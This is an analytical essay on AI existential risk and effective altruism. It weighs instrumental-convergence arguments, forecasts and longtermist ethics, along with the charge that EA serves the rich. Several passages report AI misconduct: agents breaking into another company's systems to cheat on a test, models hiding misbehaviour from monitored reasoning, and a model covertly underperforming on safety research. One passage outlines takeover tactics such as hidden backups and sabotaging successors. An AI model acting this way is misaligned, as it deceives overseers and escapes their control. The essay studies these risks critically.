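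The Hugging Face break-in avoids some of these problems, but not all of them, since nobody designed the test to tempt a model into escaping. As part of its explanation, OpenAI discusses reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure, and difficult tasks without a safe exit. A model with no acceptable way to give up may be more likely to cheat than one that can report failure.

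Other researchers doubt that training would produce power-seeking. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that training rewards models for doing well at their tasks, and that secretly plotting toward an unrelated goal doesn't help with those tasks and uses up computation that could improve the score. Richard Ngo adds that a system gains from power only if its goals are large-scale or long-term, and most goals may be neither. 80,000 Hours answers that nobody knows how strongly training discourages plotting, and that companies will want systems with bigger goals than today's. It also notes that Belrose and Pope still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at around 1%, which would be alarming as the chance of a plane crash. That comparison is a decent reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't show that power-seeking is likely.

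### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad's paper, which appeared in June 2026, is about exactly this gap. The idea that power is useful for many different goals goes by the name of instrumental convergence, and he thinks its defenders run together claims of very different strength. He separates three:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
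- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with catastrophic results.

Goal Realization is hard to deny, but Goal Pursuit does not follow from it, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even agents that do pursue power may stop well short of catastrophe. Most people want some money, few rob banks, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. The risk argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so Thorstad asks what support anyone has offered for it.

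One answer is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals people did not intend or would not want. Thorstad accepts that they will be, to some degree. Even a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But a system willing to disempower humanity would have to be far more misaligned, either valuing what happens to people far too little or valuing something else so much that it outweighs what happens to them. In Thorstad's view, no known failure comes close to that level of misalignment, and many of the standard examples involve very simple programs.

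He also thinks language models are less prone to such failures because they understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model. It refused to infect anyone and gave the right moral reasons.

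That is only partly reassuring, because what a model writes in a chat is weak evidence of what it will do with a hard task and access to a computer network. The OpenAI models that broke into another company to cheat on a test could presumably have explained why that was wrong. 80,000 Hours also distinguishes understanding values from sharing them, using the example of a historian who understands how slave owners justified themselves but has no inclination to agree with them. Still, the July incident doesn't refute Thorstad's main point. The models sought access to other people's computers because it helped with a task, which is very far from overthrowing humanity.

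Another answer is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove that seeking power is normal for agents that choose optimally. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward, and rewards count for less the later they come. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. An agent's power in a state is then, roughly, how well it could expect to do from there if it did not yet know which rewards it would have:

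Power(state) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (best achievable value from the state − reward in the state itself)

Subtracting the current reward limits power to the agent's ability to shape its future, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, a state that leaves more options open has at least as much power as one that leaves fewer.

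For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of two rooms, and the three outcomes carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six ways to assign the rewards, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred. If we knew only that an agent had some goal, we might conclude that it would resist being switched off.

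Thorstad has three objections. The simplest is that the theorem is about the wrong kind of power. "Power" here means just the ability to get what one wants, which an agent whose goal is to save the whales would also seek. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense.

For his next objection, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does nothing but count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rooms do, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there. If they would, the problem has an easy solution. If they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would realise that all those states amount to much the same thing, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, including whether they avoid shutdown.

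Finally, agents act on the values they have, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if we swapped the values he places on helping and robbing, but that doesn't mean she was safe only by luck. His upbringing made him a person who helps, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him more dangerous.

This last objection is the most damaging to the theorem. Training may shape a system's goals badly, but it does not pick them at random, so we cannot work out how probable a dangerous goal is by counting the possible ones. 80,000 Hours can make its case without the theorem, but that case still depends on training going wrong in a particular direction. The evidence so far is of training going wrong in much smaller ways.

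### Could they succeed?

80,000 Hours describes three ways AI could take over: a single superintelligent system, a huge number of copies of one roughly human-level system, or a group of different systems that collude. It develops the second in most detail. Once a system can do human-level work, companies would have good reason to run many copies of it, perhaps hundreds of millions. If the original had a hidden goal, every copy would share it. The copies could earn money, do research and take over so much of the economy that nobody could switch them off without causing a collapse. They could also hide backups, recruit human allies or sabotage their successors, and wait until they had an overwhelming advantage. 80,000 Hours counts such a takeover as an existential catastrophe even if people survive, because they would have no way to regain control.

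To explain why people might not be able to just unplug a dangerous AI, 80,000 Hours asks readers to consider how hard it would be to shut down Google's web services, which run on millions of servers in dozens of places, or to get rid of a self-spreading computer virus. Keeping a dangerous system in a sandbox used to be another popular answer, but the July break-in has weakened it considerably. Still, getting out of a sandbox is much easier for an AI than staying out while governments and companies try to shut it down. OpenAI also reports that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the break-in as unsafe.

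Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist and bestselling author, has doubts about the whole idea of a superintelligent machine. In September 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers formal debates a spectator sport. He apologised for any offence but maintained that most doom scenarios are preposterous, such as one in which an AI uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

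Alexander (2026) quotes and answers the first of Pinker's four arguments in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker thinks people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

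Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will keep improving until they pass us. He sees no good reason to think progress will stop just before then. He adds that the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, so it makes sense to speak of general ability. He also reviews Pinker's record, noting that in 2022 the two men disagreed about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and that in 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. By October 2026, Alexander points out, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

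Alexander is clearly right about the trend, and his argument does not require an all-knowing machine. But Pinker is still partly right. Unlike mathematics, which needs no laboratory, taking over the world requires factories, weapons and knowledge of how people will react, and some of that takes slow trial and error. 80,000 Hours accepts that the physical world could limit AI systems, but expects rapid progress in robotics to reduce that limit. That may happen, but AI's success at mathematics is not much evidence that it will.

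Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which criticizes "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have got in its way. Pinker remarks that 2027, which Alexander and his co-authors had considered the most likely year, was only about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so the remark is weaker than it sounds. He has better grounds for treating the story as far-fetched, since every detail makes a story less probable, and 80,000 Hours itself concedes that any specific scenario will sound like science fiction. However, the argument that a much more capable opponent would find some way to win does not depend on any particular scenario.

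Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than their tone suggests. In the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) observes that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it.

### Would people build them anyway?

Building a system that might take over the world would be reckless, but 80,000 Hours gives two kinds of reason why companies might do it anyway. They may wrongly believe that the system is safe, or they may have strong incentives to go ahead regardless.

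Developers could well believe a model is safe when it isn't, because the available tests are poor. Models often recognise when they are being tested, and might behave better then than at other times. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic gave models simple malicious goals, then applied the best safety training available. The models could emerge looking harmless but with their goals intact. OpenAI tried training models not to think about misbehaving in their written reasoning, which developers can read. This could lead the models to hide those thoughts and continue misbehaving. A developer who saw only the reasoning would have concluded that the training had worked.

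Competition makes the problem worse. A company that pauses to check its system may lose to a rival that does not, and governments may reason the same way about each other. Even a well-intentioned company has a reason to race to build advanced AI first if its leaders believe their competitors are more reckless. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, often with less testing and outside scrutiny. The Hugging Face break-in came from a model at that stage.

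The objection that the market will solve the problem, since nobody wants to buy a cleaning robot that tries to overpower its owner, applies mainly to faults that customers can see. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, for example, it acknowledged a major failure. The market protects much less against a system that conceals its goals until it can act on them, because such a system would look like a good product.

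OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits this claim rather well. Agents had sent one another unexpected messages in May and caused an outage in early July, and any steps OpenAI took in response did not prevent the intrusion that followed. After the intrusion, the company investigated, published a long report and set out plans for stricter network protections, closer monitoring of models' reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents. That is a responsible way to react to an accident, but it works as a general approach only if the accidents are small enough to learn from.

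### What nobody has yet observed

80,000 Hours acknowledges that there is no substantial evidence that AI systems pursue coherent, open-ended goals, that they develop dangerous power-seeking tendencies without prompting or manipulation, or that they systematically try to undermine human control. METR noted in May 2026 that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of models trying to undermine control or seek long-term power, though some companies monitor for such behavior.

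The second half of the year produced no clear example of an AI with a coherent, open-ended goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to get the answers to a test, which is a very limited goal.

The statement about power-seeking now needs a qualification. Those agents acquired network access and other people's credentials as a means to their goal, and nobody prompted them to. This is power-seeking in a minimal sense, but there is no sign that they sought access for any purpose beyond the test or tried to keep it.

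The statement about undermining human control is also harder to make now without qualification. In November Mowshowitz reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, covertly underperforms on safety research tasks. If people come to rely on AI for that research, a model that secretly does it badly could weaken the methods meant to keep AI under control.

How much this matters depends on why the model held back. If it did so because it objected morally to some of the tasks, the case would give some support to Thorstad's view that language models have a fairly rich grasp of morality. Even then, a model that secretly does worse work is harder to control than one that openly refuses. But poor work on one kind of task is far less than a systematic campaign against human control, and it is not in itself an attempt to gain power.

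The second of the four claims is therefore the weakest, particularly the step from breaking rules to seeking power over humanity. Companies are already building agents that carry out long plans, and have made serious mistakes with them. Whether AI could defeat humanity is also untested, but that depends on ability, which has been rising quickly. The second claim requires a motive that nobody has observed. 80,000 Hours warns that this should not reassure us much, because early systems may be too limited to show such a motive and later ones may be able to hide it. That is a fair explanation of why evidence might be missing, but it doesn't show that the motive exists or will develop. For now the claim depends on an argument about what would be useful to an AI system, and Thorstad is right that an agent can find something very useful without being willing to destroy everything else to get it.

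## How likely a catastrophe is, and whether future people must be counted

An uncertain argument can still justify a lot of work if the stakes are high enough. The usual way to make this precise is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this measure, a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is as bad as the certain loss of 80 million. Although 80,000 Hours is very unsure how likely an AI catastrophe is, it thinks even a 1% chance of human extinction is worth taking very seriously. How much weight the risk deserves depends on its probability and on whether the loss includes everyone who would otherwise have lived in the future.

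### The estimates

Carlsmith's 2021 report puts a number on the argument about loss of control. It splits the argument, as Thorstad sets it out, into six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. Powerful AI agents become feasible: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.
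4. Some misaligned ones seek power in high-impact ways: 65%.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power: 40%.
6. That is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. Readers who disagree with one can change it and recalculate the total. Someone who puts the fifth premise at 10%, because they expect people to notice the trouble and stop it, gets about 1.3%. Carlsmith later raised his total to above 10%.

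80,000 Hours also cites three larger exercises. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts from a panel that answered in May and June 2026.

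| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| 2021 | Carlsmith's reviewers | The same | From 0.00002% to above 77% |
| 2022 | Tournament's AI experts | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Tournament's superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
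| Late 2025 | Experts questioned by Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5%, or 12% with practical safeguards |
| Mid-2026 | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

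These people were answering different questions. Insiders call their personal estimate "p(doom)", but some mean literal extinction and others also count the collapse of civilisation, as Axios points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

The 2025 figures are the easiest to misread because the study's definition of catastrophe includes events that don't threaten humanity, such as Hurricane Katrina, which caused more than $100 billion of damage. The experts put the chance of false information from AI causing a catastrophe at 12.8%. For AI misalignment, they put it at about 17%, or 9% with safeguards. Misalignment is closer than "dangerous capabilities" to what 80,000 Hours fears. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments, which defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, put the chance by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. 80,000 Hours itself warns that catastrophe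 in this study falls far short of extinction. The study is good evidence that specialists expect serious harm soon, but it is very weak evidence about human extinction.

The 2023 survey asked researchers about something like extinction, and the mean answer was three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Some critics think the survey makes the field sound more alarmed than it is, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests. In the survey's defence, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the researchers answered four differently worded questions between them, and that the median was 5% on three and 10% on the other. That deals with the worry that the result depended on the wording, but it doesn't show that people who build AI are good at predicting its effects on the world.

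The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered nearly the same question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried about it than most.

The same caution applies to the alarm inside AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon posted a thread accusing his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that the thread got more than 170 million views within days. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), a leading researcher at the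 company gave that estimate after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. These researchers know the technology better than almost anyone, but Axios is right that there is no scientific method for turning that knowledge into a probability.

### How the forecasters have done so far

We can check what the tournament's forecasters predicted about AI progress, though not their forecasts of extinction. By September 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had put the chance of that happening by then at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

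This does not show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. People who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about long-term risks as people who did badly.

The 0.38% estimate does look out of date. The superforecasters who gave it also saw only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters now expect much more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that they raised their expectations of its impact by more than experts did between summer 2025 and spring 2026. If AGI comes this century, their median date for it is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts'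 date. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. In spring 2026 they predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. A model that could do three-hour tasks had appeared before the survey closed.

The mid-2026 panel thinks faster AI progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. In the panel's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Forecasters of all kinds agreed that speed raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

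The mathematician Klainerman doubts the rapid scenario. He compares self-improving AI to the attempt to make a living cell. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. He argues that AI systems likewise improve particular components under human direction, which is very far from a self-sustaining process. He expects people to keep making the major advances for the foreseeable future. His comparison is a useful warning against assuming that progress in the parts will lead to runaway improvement. But AI could become dangerous even if it still needs human help to improve. The rapid scenario requires only that AI gets very good by 2030, and people working with ever better AI tools might achieve that.

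Someone who expects slow progress and effective laws could reasonably put the risk of catastrophe below 1%, while someone who expects rapid progress could reasonably put it above 10%, and neither could prove the other wrong.

### A million generations

Longtermism raises the stakes so much that it may hardly matter whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%. Bostrom made the best-known case for this in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ people at once, so each second of delay in settling them loses the potential for a hundred trillion lives.

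Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a century's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The argument doesn't depend on people settling other galaxies. 80,000 Hours points out that the Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. At one generation per century, there would be a million generations in 100 million years. If each had eight billion people, extinction would prevent eight quadrillion lives. On these figures, a war that kills everyone is about a million times worse than one that kills 99% of people, provided that civilisation would recover from the second.

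By the same arithmetic, cutting the risk of extinction by one chance in a million would be worth eight billion lives, as many as there are people alive. Crary objects that a goal so important could justify almost any means, including actions that lead millions to suffer and die. She accepts that not all longtermists contemplate such actions, and that some actively oppose them, but she finds few safeguards in longtermist reasoning. She is right that expected value alone contains no safeguard. Someone who uses it has to add one, such as a rule against violating people's rights, and keep to it even when breaking it would have a higher expected value.

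### Is it good to add happy people?

All of these figures depend on the assumption that it is good for more happy people to exist. Someone can care about future generations without accepting that assumption. We can spare a child from stepping on broken glass in a hundred years, and she will exist whether or not we do. Extinction would instead prevent later generations from existing, so there would be nobody in those centuries for it to injure.

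Many people think that making a child happy improves the world but that having a happy child does not. Philosophers who work on population ethics call this the intuition of neutrality. According to Crary, longtermists are distinctive in rejecting this intuition and in claiming that we live at a uniquely important time. Thorstad, citing the philosophers Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, mentions the intuition as a way to deny Carlsmith's last premise. If adding happy lives does not make the world better, a future without people may not be a catastrophe, however bad the extinction was for those who died in it.

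Neutrality is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then both outcomes with a child are exactly as good as having none, and so as good as each other. But the better life is better for the child and makes no difference to anyone else, so the two outcomes can't be equally good. John Broome, a philosopher at Oxford, pressed this problem in *Weighing Lives* (2004).

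A defender of neutrality can reply that a world with an extra happy person can't be ranked against one without, since it is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. That avoids the contradiction but creates another difficulty. If having a child also makes a neighbour somewhat worse off, the defender may have to say that the result can't be ranked either, so a supposedly neutral event has cancelled out a real harm.

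Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain nothing but agony. If miserable lives count against creating people, it seems odd that happy ones should never count in favour. Frick replies that breaking a promise is wrong, but that this gives nobody a reason to make extra promises in order to keep them. Similarly, we may have to make sure that anyone we create has a good life without having any reason to create more people.

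Rejecting neutrality also has implications that are hard to accept. If a population with more total wellbeing is always better, then two trillion people with one unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, are better than ten billion people with 100 units each, or one trillion in all. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people find it hard to accept. A longtermist can avoid it by adopting a more complex theory, but every known theory has some implication that most people dislike.

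Crary thinks the whole debate over population ethics is a mistake. In her view, it makes sense only to people who believe they can survey wellbeing from "the point of view of the universe", detached from history and from just and unjust relationships between people. Without that assumption, she argues, there is no coherent question about whether creating more happy people is a moral gain.

This goes further than choosing neutrality, and it would remove the million generations from the calculation. But couples deciding whether to have a child, and governments deciding whether to encourage births, seem to face some version of the question without taking the point of view of the universe. Crary also wants a just and livable future, so she presumably wants there to be people in it. Her objection works better against multiplying lives by probabilities than against the idea that human extinction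 would be a terrible loss. It also doesn't weaken the reason everyone has to avoid extinction, which is that eight billion people would die.

Neutrality also gives less reason to discount an AI takeover that people survive. If humanity lived on for centuries without control over its future, people would lead worse lives than others could have led in their place. Different histories produce different children, so they would mostly not be the same individuals. The strictest defenders of neutrality conclude that such a future wrongs nobody, but most people would not go that far.

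### Later dangers and tiny chances

Singer, who doubts that we live at a turning point in history, has a more practical objection. Crary reports his view that if we do live at one, helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the future as almost anything else, and if we don't, it will still have done good. This is a sensible hedge for someone who has no idea how to affect the far future. It is less convincing about AI, because a researcher who learns to detect a dangerous model seems more likely to prevent a takeover than a new school is. To defend his objection here, Singer would have to argue that such research rarely works, which is a disagreement about solvability.

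Thorstad's "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023) challenges the assumption that humanity would last 100 million years if it got past AI. He argues that later people may never exist, because something else may kill everyone first. He does not propose caring less about people because they live later.

Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that humanity survives has value v. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. Adding these up, the expected value of the future is:

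v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

Getting through this century is therefore worth v ÷ r, which is v for the century itself plus the expected value of those that follow. Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks as they are. Our chance of getting through rises by f × r, and the benefit is:

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth just one century of human life, however long the Earth stays habitable. A higher risk does not make the work more valuable, because there is more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel.

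Longtermists usually reply that the danger is temporary. If humanity gets through the next century or so, it may settle other planets or use advanced AI to defend itself, and the risk may then fall close to zero. If the risk fell to one in a million per century, the expected future would be a million centuries long. This is possible, but few people have given evidence that risk will fall so far and stay there. Longtermists can add that a small chance is enough, because even a 1% chance of such lasting safety makes the expected future about 10,000 centuries long.

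The arithmetic in that reply is correct, but it makes the case depend on a small chance of an enormous benefit, and judging such chances by expected value leads to strange conclusions. A stranger might ask for your wallet and promise to create a quadrillion happy lives by magic in return. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, the expected benefit is a thousand lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging". Ignoring all chances below some threshold does not solve it neatly, because people can divide almost any serious risk into pieces small enough to ignore.

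Work on AI is quite different from the mugging because its probabilities are much larger, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is far above one in a trillion. If the risk is 10% and doubling the field's 3,000 workers would remove 1% of that risk, each added worker reduces the chance of catastrophe by about one in three million. That is a tiny effect, but voting and inspecting aircraft are worthwhile even though each vote or inspection has only a small chance of making a large difference. Doubling the whole field would cut the risk from 10% to 9.9%, or by one chance in a thousand, and governments already care about reductions of that size. The comparison with the mugging is fairer when someone multiplies that reduction by a small chance of a million-century future and a small chance that neutrality is false, and still lets the result outweigh everything else.

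### Counting only people alive today

It is possible to leave all of this out. Suppose future generations count for nothing, and the only loss from an AI catastrophe is the death of everyone now alive. The number of lives that one extra worker can expect to save is then:

population × risk × share of the risk removed by doubling effort ÷ current workers

With eight billion people, a 10% risk, 1% of it removed by doubling the effort, and 3,000 workers, the result is about 2,700 lives. All these inputs are illustrative. The probability comes from the upper part of the expert estimates, the number of workers from 80,000 Hours' guess of "a few thousand", and the 1% from nothing firmer than judgement. Changing them gives very different answers:

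| Risk | Doubling effort removes 1% of it | Removes 0.1% | Removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,700 lives | 270 | 27 |
| 3% (the tournament's experts) | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| 0.38% (its superforecasters) | 100 | 10 | 1 |

For comparison, someone who gives $100,000 to a charity that saves a child's life for $3,000 saves about 33 lives. If doubling the effort on AI removes 1% of the risk, an extra worker saves more lives than that donor, even at the superforecasters' estimate of the risk. But if doubling the effort removes only 0.01% of the risk, the extra worker saves about 27 lives, fewer than the donor, even when the risk is 10%.

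So the guess about solvability matters as much as the probability, though people argue about it far less. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. At 1% solvability, the sceptics' figure gives 32 lives, almost exactly what the donation achieves. The worried group's figure gives about 5,300 lives at 1% solvability, but only 53 at 0.01%. Someone who thinks disaster likely and research nearly useless should therefore value the work about as much as someone who thinks disaster very unlikely and research fairly useful. Thousands of people have estimated the probability, but nobody has run a comparable survey on how much of the risk another thousand researchers would remove. Some of their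 work could even make things worse.

Several simplifications favour AI, the biggest of which concerns time. If removing 1% of the risk requires the extra people to work on it for their whole careers, their work should be compared with a career of donations. Giving $100,000 a year for 40 years would save over 1,300 lives, about half of the 2,700. Few people can give that much, but for those who can, it would remove most of AI's advantage. The formula also assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone, whereas Carlsmith's estimates include takeovers that people survive. And if the catastrophe came late in the century, many of today's eight billion people would already have died of other causes.

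The mid-2026 panel's forecasts concern a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which allows a more cautious estimate. If it killed exactly a tenth, and doubling the effort removed 1% of the risk, an extra worker would save about 270 lives with rapid AI progress and about 50 with slow progress. Both figures are higher than the number of lives saved by a single $100,000 donation, but far lower than the number saved by making such donations throughout a career.

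The case for working on AI can therefore hold without longtermism, though by a much smaller margin and only if the work is reasonably effective. Putting AI first is harder to justify, because if future people don't count, a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves civilisation standing is an eighth as bad as extinction, which brings other dangers closer to AI in importance. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow.

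People alive today may also lose something if AI arrives later. Bostrom noticed in 2003 that speed matters as well as safety to anyone who counts only existing people. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths, as many as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would prevent. A longtermist can treat the harm from such a delay as negligible. Someone who counts only the living has to ask how much safer each year of delay would make AI, and has more reason to prefer research that makes AI safer without slowing it down.

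## The charge that effective altruism is an ethics of the rich

The comparisons so far have all started with someone who has a career to plan or $100,000 to give away. Some of the movement's harshest critics object to that starting point. They think EA is a morality made for wealthy people, and that this distorts its advice about malaria as much as its advice about AI.

"Ethics of the rich" is a convenient label for this charge, but the critics' own phrases vary. The podcast episode *Benevolent Billionaire Despotism and US Media’s Softball Treatment of ‘Effective Altruism’* attacks EA as a "100-year-old rich person ideology". The political philosopher Leif Wenar calls it "a secular religion of the elites" in Silicon Valley (Wenar's *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* appeared in 2024, around the time of Bankman-Fried's sentencing). According to Jacobin's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective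 Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* (2023), it gives the ultrarich "a moral justification of their position". Phrases like these run together three claims:

- **Standpoint:** EA speaks to people with money to give, and asks only how they should spend it.
- **Method:** measuring wellbeing from an impartial distance hides injustices that people can see only if they know the history.
- **Effect:** EA leaves the economic order alone and flatters those who profit from it.

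A critic can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Scharpf, an economist, makes the claim about effect in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026), but she admires EA's method. She complains that EA took it from development economists such as Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who won a Nobel Prize in 2019 for testing anti-poverty programmes by experiment. Crary makes all three claims and thinks the method is the underlying cause of the problems.

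### Advice for people with money

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made an early and influential version of the charge in her 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. A post on the movement's forum, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, called her review some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time.

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, Srinivasan examines how MacAskill compares careers. A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives, but if she turned the job down, someone else would probably take it and save most of them. A financier who gave $50,000 a year to a malaria charity for 40 years would save around 580 people who would otherwise have died, so by this reasoning the financier does more good. Srinivasan points out that the reasoning assumes everyone else will carry on as before. It covers only what one person should do,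 and leaves out what a community, a class or a state could do.

Her argument, together with related ones from Crary and the philosopher Eric Schliesser, comes to this:

1. EA advises individuals on how to use their money and careers, and treats the world around them as fixed.
2. What people ought to do with their wealth depends partly on how they came to have it, and on what they could change by acting together.
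3. So EA leaves out things that affect what its audience ought to do.

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) focuses on how people got their wealth. She complains that effective altruists never ask why they have an audience with money to spare. Many theorists she cites think rich countries owe their advantages partly to treating nature and the unpaid work of women and marginalised people as free resources.

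Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, makes a similar point about Singer's drowning child. Nobody at the pond should stop to ask how the child fell in, but the world's poorest people may be poor partly because of bad institutions and past oppression, and a moral theory that looks only forward leaves out reparations. He also finds it odd that EA, which calls itself a movement and so plainly understands collective action, seldom uses it to change institutions.

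The first premise fairly describes 80,000 Hours' formula for one extra person or dollar. But "people with money" covers many people. Srinivasan notes that in 2015 an income above £34,000 a year put someone in the richest 1% of the world, which would include many of the academics who write against EA. She included herself, and halfway through MacAskill's book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in Uganda and Kenya.

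The second premise is true in at least some cases. Someone who has stolen a wallet owes the money to its owner, even if a malaria charity would do more good with it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends the movement, can accept this. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) says that EA need not be the whole of morality. It can be one project in a well-rounded life, and people can meet their special obligations first. He also mentions Chiara Cordelli's argument that billionaires with illegitimate fortunes have no right to spend them as they please. Chappell thinks this helps EA, because such billionaires would then have to give in the best way available.

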